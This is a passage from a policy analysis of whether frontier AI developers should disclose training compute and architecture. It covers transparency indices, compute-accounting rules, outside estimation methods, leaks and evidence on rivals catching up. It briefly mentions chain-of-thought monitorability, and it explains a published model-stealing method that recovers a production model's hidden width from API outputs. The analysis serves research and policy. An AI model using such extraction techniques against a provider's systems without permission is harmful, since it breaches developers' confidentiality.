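The same disclosure would interest competitors. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. The technique is not new, but competitors would value confirmation of how far a leading developer had taken it. Several of the safety experts Kahn quotes worried less about Astra than about other companies copying and extending the method, and a detailed description could make copying easier. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought readable. If that standard limited the depth of hidden processing, developers would have to disclose that depth to somebody to show that they complied.

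### The argument from variation

Wan and colleagues have a more general reply to developers who say they cannot risk publishing. In the 2025 index, companies are least open about the resources behind their models, but they also differ most from one another on this topic. IBM scored 95 out of 100 overall and met six indicators that no other company met. Wan and colleagues infer from such differences that a company's openness depends mostly on how much it prioritizes transparency, rather than on industry-wide pressures.

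For the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers asked companies to submit reports instead of relying on what was already public. The companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and several revealed their training compute or hardware for the first time. A company that publishes a number because academics asked for it probably did not consider the number very dangerous.

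But IBM and Writer, the only companies that earned every compute point in 2025, do not train the largest models. Infobae's estimate for Astra is 250 to 500 times what IBM spent on its final pre-training run. A company far behind the leaders has fewer methods the leaders would want to copy, and it may win business customers by being open. IBM's example shows that a company can publish everything and stay in business, but it is weak evidence about what OpenAI would lose.

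Scores vary much less among the largest American developers. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle of the overall ranking, and none earned more than two of the nine compute points. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies share an incentive to avoid a very low score but lack an incentive to stand out. Such pressure on the whole group fits poorly with the idea that each company simply chooses how open to be.

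Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a better test than anything from IBM. Meta published the model's size, token count, architecture and training compute, which was well above the EU's threshold. But it was also giving the weights away, so it had already decided not to make money by selling exclusive access to the model. DeepSeek is a similar case. No company in the index has published the compute of a closed model near the frontier, the case that matters most to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The variation argument therefore undermines a claim that disclosure is impossible for AI developers in general, but not the narrower claim that it would harm these three.

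### Compute as a weakening proxy

Erben and colleagues favour compute thresholds, but they agree with Google that better methods make compute a flawed proxy for capability. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, developers could match a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP two years later using only 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold.

Newer kinds of training and use further weaken the link between training compute and performance. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 get better results by doing more computation when they answer a question, and the training total does not include that computation. Two companies could train identical models with identical compute, and one could get better answers by letting its model compute for longer. Developers also use models to generate training data for other models, and they can have a model learn by playing against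 itself, as DeepMind did with the game-playing system AlphaZero. In both cases, much of the computation goes into running a model rather than adjusting its parameters.

Erben and colleagues still consider training compute the best available proxy for a model's capability before its release. Developers can estimate it before training begins, outsiders can verify it without seeing the model's design, and a developer that cuts compute to avoid a rule usually gets a weaker model. They recommend using a compute threshold only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and reviewing it twice a year. They would raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP because they think the current one covers too many older models. A compute figure used this way only has to separate the largest training runs from the rest.

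The objection also doesn't affect several uses of the figures. A training run's electricity use and cost depend on how much computation took place, whatever the model can do. Researchers measuring progress in methods need compute figures even more when compute stops tracking capability, because they are trying to measure the gap between the two. The objection is much stronger against the idea that the public can judge how dangerous a model is from its FLOP total. Direct tests, like OpenAI's tests of Astra's monitorability, are better for that.

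### What counts as training compute

Publishing a compute total achieves little if every developer counts differently. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the final run of a small model. It uses distillation, training the small model on the outputs of a larger one that took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It also spends 2 × 10²⁴ on generating synthetic data and 4 × 10²⁴ on versions that it discards. The final run alone is below the EU's threshold, but the whole project used 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, seven times as much. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at each task and the developer may train it on only some of them, so somebody also has to decide whether the other attempts count.

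In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) note that Hooker and other researchers identified such problems in 2024 and that they remained unresolved. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, for which DeepSeek reported a direct development cost of less than $6 million. According to Casper and colleagues, the company had relied heavily on distillation from DeepSeek-R1, whose cost it had not reported. The $6 million was therefore not comparable with another company's whole development budget.

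Several groups have proposed rules for what to count. Sevilla and colleagues recommended counting only the final run, which is the easiest figure to report, although they thought including experiments would be more rigorous. The Frontier Model Forum, whose method Google endorses, also favours a narrow count. Casper and colleagues say this method covers only end-to-end training and leaves out discarded branches and repeated calculations, and argue that it would let developers hide much of their work from regulators. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly contributes to changing a released model's parameters, unless it meets clear criteria for exclusion.

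Casper and colleagues would count everything the developer spends compute on to create the model, including data generation, teacher models and failed versions. They make two main exceptions:

- Developers could leave out the compute behind models and data that others have released for free. This exception might not cover anything the same developer had released within, for example, the previous six months. Otherwise it could publish a half-finished model and then treat the compute behind it as free.
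- They could leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, such as testing for national security dangers, so that the rules don't discourage it. They would have to justify each such exclusion to auditors.

Developers could use reasonable estimates where exact numbers are unavailable. Casper and colleagues also want separate legal thresholds for compute and cost, because a company could stay under one by changing how it gets its data. Data from human workers is expensive but takes almost no compute, while machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot of compute.

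Casper and colleagues accept that any rule will leave grey areas, such as basic research that a developer later uses in a model. Erben and colleagues warn that any legal definition gives developers a reason to design around it. Casper and colleagues would therefore require developers to itemise what they counted, estimated and left out.

An itemised account would let readers add up the same items for every company, making the totals much easier to compare. It would also show competitors how a developer divides its compute among pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which a single total does not reveal. Casper and colleagues have in mind something like the records that companies send to financial regulators, and a detailed account may be better suited to a regulator than to the public. A developer that publishes only a total can make it much more useful by stating which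 counting rule it followed.

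## How much outsiders can already work out

Publishing a figure adds little risk if rivals already know it, and how much they know depends on the developer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, has tried to find every model trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and by about mid-2025 it had listed 33. It considers its compute estimates high-precision for nine of them, low-precision for 14 and speculative for ten. None of the nine is from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. For eight models, all from OpenAI or Google, it gives no number and says only that the model probably passed the threshold.

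### Estimates from published details

Where it can, Epoch AI uses the two standard formulas, which start from parameters and training tokens or from chips and training time. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, shows how well they agree, because DeepSeek published the inputs to both. The model has 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-R1, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The first formula gives:

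6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek also reported 2.664 million GPU-hours of pre-training on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for export to China with slower connections between chips but the same peak speed at the usual precision. At full utilisation, those hours would amount to 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Utilisation of 30–40% gives 2.8–3.8 × 10²⁴. The two formulas match at about 35%, the same utilisation as for Llama 3.1 405B.

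*Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues) recommends assuming 30% utilization for language models. An outsider who made this assumption and knew only which chips DeepSeek used and for how many hours would have come within 15% of the first formula's answer.

Outsiders can still get the estimate badly wrong. Using all 671 billion parameters instead of only the active ones gives 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high. The number format can also cause an error, because DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic in an 8-bit format, for which the chip's peak speed is twice as high. Assuming 30–40% of that higher peak gives about double the right answer.

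Developers of closed models rarely publish this much, so Epoch AI often has to estimate their training compute from partial information. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. From this, Epoch AI could only estimate that the run took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a ninefold range. Its estimate for xAI's Grok-3, 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is the largest on the list. It is also one of the nine estimates Epoch AI trusts most, because xAI and its owner, Elon Musk, had talked publicly about the hardware and training time, which can be enough to work out training compute even if a company never publishes a total.

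### Estimates from test scores

When a developer publishes no usable information about a model's training compute, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's test scores. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models with known compute and finds how much compute would produce the closed model's score. It takes the median of these estimates. Because training methods improve over time, it fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

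Epoch AI checked this method by hiding the known compute of one model at a time and estimating it from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. For Llama 3.1 405B, the method gave 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 3.8 × 10²⁵. For DeepSeek-V2, it gave 4.6 times the true figure.

The error for DeepSeek-V2 arises because the method rests on the assumption that developers all get about the same performance from their compute, so its estimate is too high when a developer has unusually good methods. A rival therefore can't use such an estimate to find out whether a competitor's methods are better. A published compute total would help the rival do so because it doesn't depend on the model's performance, and this is the best reason for keeping even a bare compute figure secret.

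Epoch AI also doesn't apply the method to reasoning models, because their scores depend partly on how much computation they do while answering. Most leading models are now reasoning models, so outsiders can't use the method on the models for which they most need it.

### Power, prices and speed

Outsiders can also learn about a company's computing capacity from its data centres and bills. Satellite images can show a site's buildings and cooling equipment, which limit how much power it can use and therefore how many chips it can run. Some companies state their power capacity. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s.

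This number can be roughly checked against OpenAI's spending on cloud computing, which was reportedly $16 billion in 2025. At $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for an average of about 900,000 H100s over the year, which is plausible for a fleet that grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million.

The evidence on Anthropic is less consistent. Epoch AI cites an internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or around 70% of OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was just over 40% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's spending may have risen sharply late in the year, which would raise its year-end capacity more than its annual bill.

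Even an exact count of a company's chips would give only an upper limit on the compute used for one training run, because the company also uses its chips for experiments and for serving customers. If OpenAI had used all the chips it had at the end of 2024 for a single 90-day run at 35% utilisation, the run would have reached 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is about 17 times Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

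Prices offer a clue to a model's size, since larger models cost more to run. *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes on the model, says that OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for it, and suggests that these prices probably reflect the model's size. They were 15 and 10 times GPT-4o's launch prices. But OpenAI had since cut GPT-4o's prices, and GPT-4.5's were 30 and 15 times the newer ones. A price also includes a profit margin, which outsiders don't know.

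A model's writing speed is more directly related to its size. To produce each token, the chips must read all the active parameters from memory. A server with eight H100s can read about 27 trillion bytes per second. If it writes 100 tokens per second for one user, it can read at most 270 billion bytes per token. The model could then have up to 270 billion active parameters at one byte each, or 540 billion at half a byte each.

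Outsiders can estimate a model's size from its price and speed, but Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, puts the uncertainty of such estimates at a factor of two or more. Outsiders usually have to guess the type and number of chips and the number format. Some developers also speed up a large model by having a small one draft several tokens for it to check, which makes the large model seem smaller than it is.

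### Measuring a model's width from its outputs

A model's outputs can sometimes reveal part of its architecture exactly. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) showed this for the hidden width, the number of values the model uses to represent its state at each token.

Just before a model writes a token, it has a list of h numbers, where h is its hidden width. Its last layer multiplies this list by a fixed matrix, W, to produce l scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. In the smallest original Llama model, h is 4,096 and l is 32,000, so only 4,096 of the scores can vary independently. If h were 2, every possible list of scores would be a weighted sum of the same two fixed lists, however large the vocabulary.

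The same point can be written with matrices. Let H contain the hidden states for n different prompts, one per column, and let Q contain the resulting scores. Then:

Q = W × H, so rank(Q) ≤ h

The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its columns in which none is a mixture of the others. The rank of Q grows with n until it reaches h, then stops. Rounding errors blur the exact rank, so Carlini and colleagues looked for a sharp drop in the size of the independent components. Their estimate was within one of the true width for five of six open-weight models. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

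Researchers tested a method for working out a model's width on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission, and OpenAI confirmed that all five results were correct.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
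| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Carlini and colleagues published the first three widths because they thought disclosure was harmless once OpenAI had retired those models. OpenAI asked them not to publish the other two. This suggests that OpenAI considered even one number about a current model's architecture sensitive, but was less concerned about obsolete models. Delaying publication might therefore answer part of the objection to disclosure.

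The width alone doesn't give the size of the model. For a standard transformer in which every parameter is active, a good approximation is:

parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width²

GPT-3 had 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which gives about 174 billion parameters. Someone who knew only the width would have to guess the number of layers to estimate the parameter count, and for a mixture-of-experts model they would also need the number and size of the experts.

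Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method beyond the last layer. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) extends the mathematics to the layer beneath and finds that outputs can also reveal a bottleneck there. After Carlini and colleagues reported their results, OpenAI and Google changed their services to prevent such measurements or make them more expensive. A developer could also mislead outsiders, as Carlini and colleagues showed by padding the last layer of GPT-2 Small with noise so that the model appeared to be 1,024 wide.

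### Estimating size from what a model knows

More recent work tries to estimate a model's parameter count from its knowledge of obscure facts. A model can't calculate the year a little-known bridge opened the way it can calculate a sum, so it must have stored the date to know it. Earlier research found that models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model that knows more obscure facts probably has more parameters.

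Li, the chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, used language models and public databases to help write 1,400 questions, ranging from common knowledge to the research fields of rarely cited computer scientists. He fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, and found that a tenfold increase in parameters adds about 15.9 percentage points to the score. He then uses the line to estimate a closed model's size from its score. These estimates are sensitive to small differences in score, since five more points double the estimated size.

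When Li left out one open-weight model at a time and estimated its size from the others, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and the 90% range was a factor of 3.2 in either direction. He estimates that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters (range 1.5 to 15.1 trillion) and Claude Fable 5 about 3.5 trillion (range 1.1 to 11.2 trillion). The true uncertainty at this scale is probably greater, since Li had only two calibration points above one trillion parameters.

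Li's method also scores a refusal to answer the same as a wrong answer, so it underestimates the size of models that refuse more often. His estimates fall from 892 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.5 to 236 billion for Claude Opus 4.8, but he doesn't believe the models shrank. The later ones refuse far more often.

Li's estimates depend heavily on the scoring, as an independent check showed. The first version of his paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran his code and found two main problems. The code raised negative scores at each difficulty level to zero, although the paper said it didn't. This helped small models, which lose more points for wrong guesses. Sturb and LawrenceC also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong. When they corrected both problems, the estimate for GPT-5.5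 fell to about 1.5 trillion. They warned readers not to treat that figure as a confident estimate either.

Li replied that he had produced the paper in about four days with AI agents and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. In the revised version, he stopped deducting points for wrong answers, which gave the estimate of 4.7 trillion. The three estimates for GPT-5.5 differ by more than a factor of six, and a better fit to the open-weight models doesn't show which is right. Sturb and LawrenceC found another scoring rule that fitted those models even better than Li's original but gave sizes for the closed models that they considered implausibly low.

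Li found that factual knowledge follows a model's total parameters much more closely than its active ones. The formula for training compute uses the active count, so even a perfect estimate based on factual knowledge would leave out a number outsiders need. They would have to combine it with an estimate based on speed or price to learn much about how the developer trained the model.

### Leaks and rivals' claims

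Most of what the public believes about GPT-4's size comes from leaks. In March 2023 the news site Semafor reported that the model had one trillion parameters. That June, the programmer George Hotz said it consisted of eight models of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in all. In July the research firm SemiAnalysis published a much more detailed account. It described a mixture-of-experts model with about 1.8 trillion parameters, of which about 280 billion were active, trained on 13 trillion tokens. Training supposedly took 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, at 32–36% utilisation.

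SemiAnalysis's figures for GPT-4 are consistent with each other. The parameter and token counts imply 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the hardware figures imply 1.9–2.4 × 10²⁵. But they could still be wrong, since anyone who knew or guessed some of the figures could have calculated the others, and OpenAI has never confirmed them. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP from GPT-4's hardware and training time, but this may not be independent confirmation, because OpenAI published neither of those inputs.

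In April 2026 Musk publicly gave figures, still unverified, for the size of Anthropic's Claude models. He runs a competitor and might have good sources, but he also has an interest in how his own models compare with Claude. Outsiders cannot check his figures precisely. Li's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, ranges from about 500 billion to 5.1 trillion parameters.

### GPT-5 and the missing estimates for 2026

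Outsiders can be far wrong about a model's training compute when they rely on past trends, as GPT-5 showed. OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each full generation of GPT. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue that trend. Instead, OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

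Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says developers had learned to get much more out of post-training, the stage in which they teach a pre-trained model to reason and follow instructions. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, OpenAI spent $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it. In the same illustration, the new techniques could produce the same overall performance with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could have applied the techniques to a larger model, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time, and it was under pressure from competitors.

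Epoch AI was confident about which model used more compute but not about the amounts. Its figures for GPT-4.5 differ by a factor of almost five. It estimated 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP from test scores. At $2 per H100-hour and 35% utilisation, $200 million of pre-training would buy about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI also says in a note that it expects GPT-4.5 to have cost somewhat less than the roughly $500 million spent on xAI's Grok 4, which would allow up to 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

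If OpenAI had published the training compute for GPT-5, people would have known immediately that the final run used less than GPT-4.5's. The figure could also have misled them about OpenAI's total effort. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

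There is little public evidence about the compute used to train recent closed models. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that it had limited data on those released after early 2025. Infobae published an estimate, without giving a source, that GPT-6 Astra was trained on 100,000 chips for 90 to 120 days. That would amount to 2.7–3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP if the chips were H100s at 35% utilisation, and more than twice as much if they were Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

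Training details were already missing for many models in 2024. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) found 81 models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, and another 86 that might have passed that threshold but lacked confirmed training details. The method of estimating compute from test scores has since stopped working for the leading models. For a closed model from 2026, the public's uncertainty about training compute is probably at least as wide as the fivefold range for GPT-4.5.

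### What rival laboratories know

A leading laboratory almost certainly has better estimates of a competitor's training compute and architecture than the public does. It can compare the competitor's test scores with those of its own recent models, including reasoning models, and it knows exactly how much compute each of its own models took. It also knows what it costs to run models of different sizes on current chips, so it can learn more from a competitor's prices and speed.

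Rivals also study each other, as OpenAI did in its memo about Anthropic's power capacity. In 2024 the start-up Inflection said it had trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute, which implies that it had a figure for GPT-4 that OpenAI had never published. Most of the researchers who measured the widths of the GPT-3.5 models worked at Google DeepMind, so people at one of OpenAI's main competitors learned two numbers that the public still doesn't have.

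Some AI companies rent chips to their competitors. Anthropic rents computing power from Google and, under a 2026 deal, all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. A supplier knows how many chips it has rented out and for how long, but it may not know what the customer ran on them. Its contract may also restrict how it uses the information it has.

None of this shows that rivals know the training compute of a particular model. The OpenAI memo was an estimate, and it covered Anthropic's whole fleet. A well-funded lab can probably estimate the compute of a competitor's training run to within a factor of two or three, but no one has publicly tested such estimates. With that accuracy, the lab would notice if a competitor cut its compute needs tenfold, but it would miss the roughly 1.2-fold gains that Amodei says leading companies often find. A published total could reveal those smaller gains only if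 it were given to more than the one significant figure that the transparency index asks for.

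## Whether the figures help a rival catch up

Whether exact figures for a leading model would help a rival catch up depends on what the rival lacks. To match the model, a rival needs money, chips, data, experienced staff, good methods, and enough confidence in an approach to spend heavily on it.

| What a rival needs | What training compute tells it | What a parameter count tells it | What a detailed architecture tells it |
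|---|---|---|---|
| Money | The budget for the final run | Roughly what the model costs to serve | Little |
| Chips | How many it needs for a run of a given length | How much memory the model needs | Which chips suit the design |
| Data | The number of tokens, if it also knows the active parameters | The number of tokens, if it also knows the compute | Nothing |
| Staff | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, though it saves some of their time |
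| Methods | How efficient the developer's methods are | The balance between size and data, if it also knows the compute | A design to copy |
| Confidence | The scale at which the approach worked | The size at which it worked | That the design works at scale |

A rival that learns how many chips it needs still has to get them. It can use the figures more directly to choose methods and to gain confidence that they will work, so the historical evidence matters most on those two points.

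### The spread of models like GPT-3

In 2022 Ben Cottier spent about 500 hours studying how GPT-3 and eight similar language models came about. His summary, Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, draws on public documents and on interviews or emails with about 30 experts. Seven of the nine were what he called GPT-3-like, meaning similar to GPT-3 in design and at least about as capable. Many of his numbers are rough estimates, and he says some could be wrong by a factor of ten.

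OpenAI disclosed GPT-3's training compute and architecture when it published GPT-3 in May 2020. The first successful attempt to copy the model, Meta's OPT-175B, still took 23 months, so a lack of those details did not cause the delay. Meta shared the weights with approved researchers in May 2022. DeepMind had produced a better model, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after GPT-3.

Cottier thinks the main obstacle was the cost of compute, followed by finding people with the right experience. He estimates that OpenAI spent $49 million on compute for GPT-3, including experiments, and that Meta spent $6 million on its copy two years later, partly because chips had improved. In a typical project of this kind, compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries.

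Money and skill could partly replace each other. With about $2 million for compute, a team would have needed staff and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With about $10 million, it could have afforded more failed runs, and about four people with a combined two years of full-time experience training large models would have been enough.

Cottier also estimates that knowing all the hyperparameters of a model like GPT-3 saves 8% of the compute needed to replicate it, with a range of 1% to 20%. Hyperparameters are the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the number of layers and how quickly the parameters change. EleutherAI, an independent research group, based the settings for its GPT-NeoX-20B model on GPT-3's instead of searching for its own, which Cottier thinks shortened the project by about a month. A lack of open-source training code delayed the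 same project by about two months and Meta by about two weeks.

An 8% saving on Meta's $6 million is about $500,000. If the same share applied to a $1 billion project, a rival would save $80 million but still need the other $920 million.

An important limitation of these estimates is that the developers of all nine models published their architecture and training settings, so Cottier had no secretive developer to compare them with. He found that a lack of methods did not hold anyone back much, but this was partly because most of the methods were public.

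Copying published figures can also mean copying mistakes. Meta gave its model 175 billion parameters because GPT-3 had that many, but GPT-3 was much too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Cottier estimates that a developer using the ratio of parameters to training data that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 could have matched GPT-3 with about a third of the compute.

If DeepMind had kept its scaling research secret but published Chinchilla's parameter count and training compute, a rival could still have calculated that Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, seen that it outperformed much larger models, and tried the same ratio. Cutting compute by two thirds is worth far more than the 8% that Cottier attributes to hyperparameters. Google's worry about triangulation is therefore reasonable when a developer has found a way to divide its compute that nobody else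 knows about yet. Today, that might be a new division between pre-training and reinforcement learning.

### GPT-4 and o1

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, compute and architecture, and the model led Epoch AI's index of model capabilities for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months. OpenAI had released an early version, o1-preview, in September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason before answering, but did not give enough detail for others to repeat the method. About four months later, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and described its training method.

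| OpenAI model | Did OpenAI publish the figures? | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Yes | Gopher (better) | 7 months |
| GPT-3 | Yes | OPT-175B (about equal, weights shared) | 23 months |
| GPT-4 | No | Claude 3 Opus (better) | About 12 months |
| GPT-4 | No | Llama 3.1 405B (about equal, open weights) | 16 months |
| o1-preview | No | DeepSeek-R1 (close, open weights) | 4 months |

Open models caught up faster after OpenAI stopped publishing the figures. If secrecy were the main thing protecting OpenAI's lead, they should have taken longer, but too much else changed at the same time to know how long GPT-4 would have led if OpenAI had published everything. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 brought much more money into the field. Chips improved, experienced staff moved between companies, and a detailed account of GPT-4's design leaked four months after its release.

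The dates are not fully comparable either. Cottier counted Gopher from when DeepMind built it, but DeepMind did not publish it until December 2021, 19 months after GPT-3. The lag for DeepSeek-R1 may also understate how far behind open models were. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on the WeirdML programming tests, calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model but adds that it did not fully catch up. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, go further, saying that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work.

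DeepSeek also had other help. It already had a strong base model in DeepSeek-V3, and OpenAI had told everyone that reinforcement learning was the direction to try. Outsiders could also learn from o1's answers. By November 2024, two months after o1-preview came out, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had used about 5,000 answers from o1 to help train one of Alibaba's models. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models, according to Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*

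In both cases, determined rivals came close within 4 to 16 months even though the figures were withheld. The cases don't show whether publishing the figures would have let rivals do so much sooner.

### Models that reuse DeepSeek-V3's design

The best evidence that publishing a detailed architecture helps competitors comes from DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek released the model's weights and a long technical report in December 2024. The model's attention mechanism compresses what it stores about earlier tokens, so the model needs less memory when it runs. Most layers also contain 256 experts, of which each token uses eight, plus one expert that every token uses.

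The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025, less than seven months later. Its technical report describes the architecture as similar to DeepSeek-V3's. Moonshot kept the compressed attention and the layer width, raised the number of experts from 256 to 384, and halved the number of attention heads, the parallel units that do the attention calculations. The French company Mistral used nearly the same layout for Mistral Large 3 in December 2025, with fewer but larger experts. That model has 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, compared with 671 billion and 37 billion for DeepSeek-V3.

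Moonshot still had to pay for a full training run. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2 took 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost as much as DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴. But Moonshot had less design work to do and took less risk, because it knew that the architecture worked at this scale and could focus its experiments on improving it.

The harm to DeepSeek from the copying is much harder to measure. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.6 in November 2025 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5 a month later, a difference well within the uncertainty of the scores. Training each model took an estimated 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Moonshot, which had borrowed DeepSeek's design, had therefore matched DeepSeek within a year. But it might have done so with another design, and there is no public estimate of how many customers DeepSeek lost because of the copying.

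DeepSeek had also given away its weights, so other companies could already sell access to its model. This probably affected DeepSeek's sales more than a competitor's use of a similar architecture did. OpenAI or Anthropic would have more to lose from publishing a new design, because they earn most of their money from models that nobody else can run.

The example has another weakness as evidence about written disclosure. Because DeepSeek had released the weights, Moonshot and Mistral could check that their versions of the design worked the same way. A competitor with only a written description would have to do more work and could make mistakes. Even so, two well-funded companies chose DeepSeek's design over one of their own, which is good evidence that architectural details have competitive value.

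### Scale and proprietary methods

How much a rival could gain from copying methods depends on how much of a leader's advantage comes from them. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure this with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, corrected for lucky guesses. They then fitted this equation:

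ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = a + b × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The left-hand side, the log-odds, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where scores change more slowly. The period term captures methods that spread through the whole industry over time. The developer term captures advantages that one company has across its models, the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder covers everything particular to one model. The fitted value of b is 0.79, so ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds.

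Dividing any of the other terms by b converts it into compute. The period term for the latest models, for example, is 0.692 higher than for the earliest:

10^(0.692 ÷ 0.789) ≈ 7.5

A developer in early 2023 would therefore have needed about 7.5 times as much compute as a developer in late 2024 to get the same score.

Across all the models, compute explains 32% of the differences in performance, the developer explains 14%, and almost half is residual. Compute matters much more for the best models. Mertens and colleagues compared Llama 2 70B, the top model of their first period, with GPT-4.5, the top model of the last. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. They attribute +2.9 to compute, +0.7 to methods that the industry shared, +0.3 to the developers' own advantages, and −1.3 to features of the individual models (the figures don't sum exactly because of rounding).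 On this account, extra compute alone more than explains the improvement.

However, the calculation assumes that GPT-4.5 used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, based on an outside estimate of its size and training data. That is 13 to 60 times the 6.4 × 10²⁵ to 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI's various estimates allow. If Epoch AI is right and the rest of the equation stays the same, compute contributed 1.5 to 2.0 of the 2.5 points, or about 60–80% of the improvement rather than all of it. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the models whose compute estimates came from this source and again found that compute mattered most, but this excluded many of the closed models that the question is about.

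The developer terms are also too uncertain to show how much OpenAI or Anthropic has to protect. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as a typical small developer, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. OpenAI's term corresponds to a factor of about 10, but its standard error is nearly as large as the term, so the data are consistent with no advantage. The same is true of Anthropic and xAI. The developer term also combines the effects of architecture with those of data, fine-tuning, distillation and engineering, so it cannot show how much a new architecture contributes by itself.

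Mertens and colleagues left reasoning models out of their analysis because their data did not include the compute these models use while answering. Nearly all of today's leading models are reasoning models, and methods might matter more for them. When the ten excluded models were added, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though scale remained the largest factor.

Methods mattered much more for smaller models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a score of 15% fell by a factor of 50 in about two years, and proprietary and shared methods contributed about equally. A company that wants to sell a nearly as good model at a lower price would therefore benefit more from a leader's methods than a company trying to build the most capable model. The second company's bigger problem is probably access to chips.

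### The lag of open-weight models

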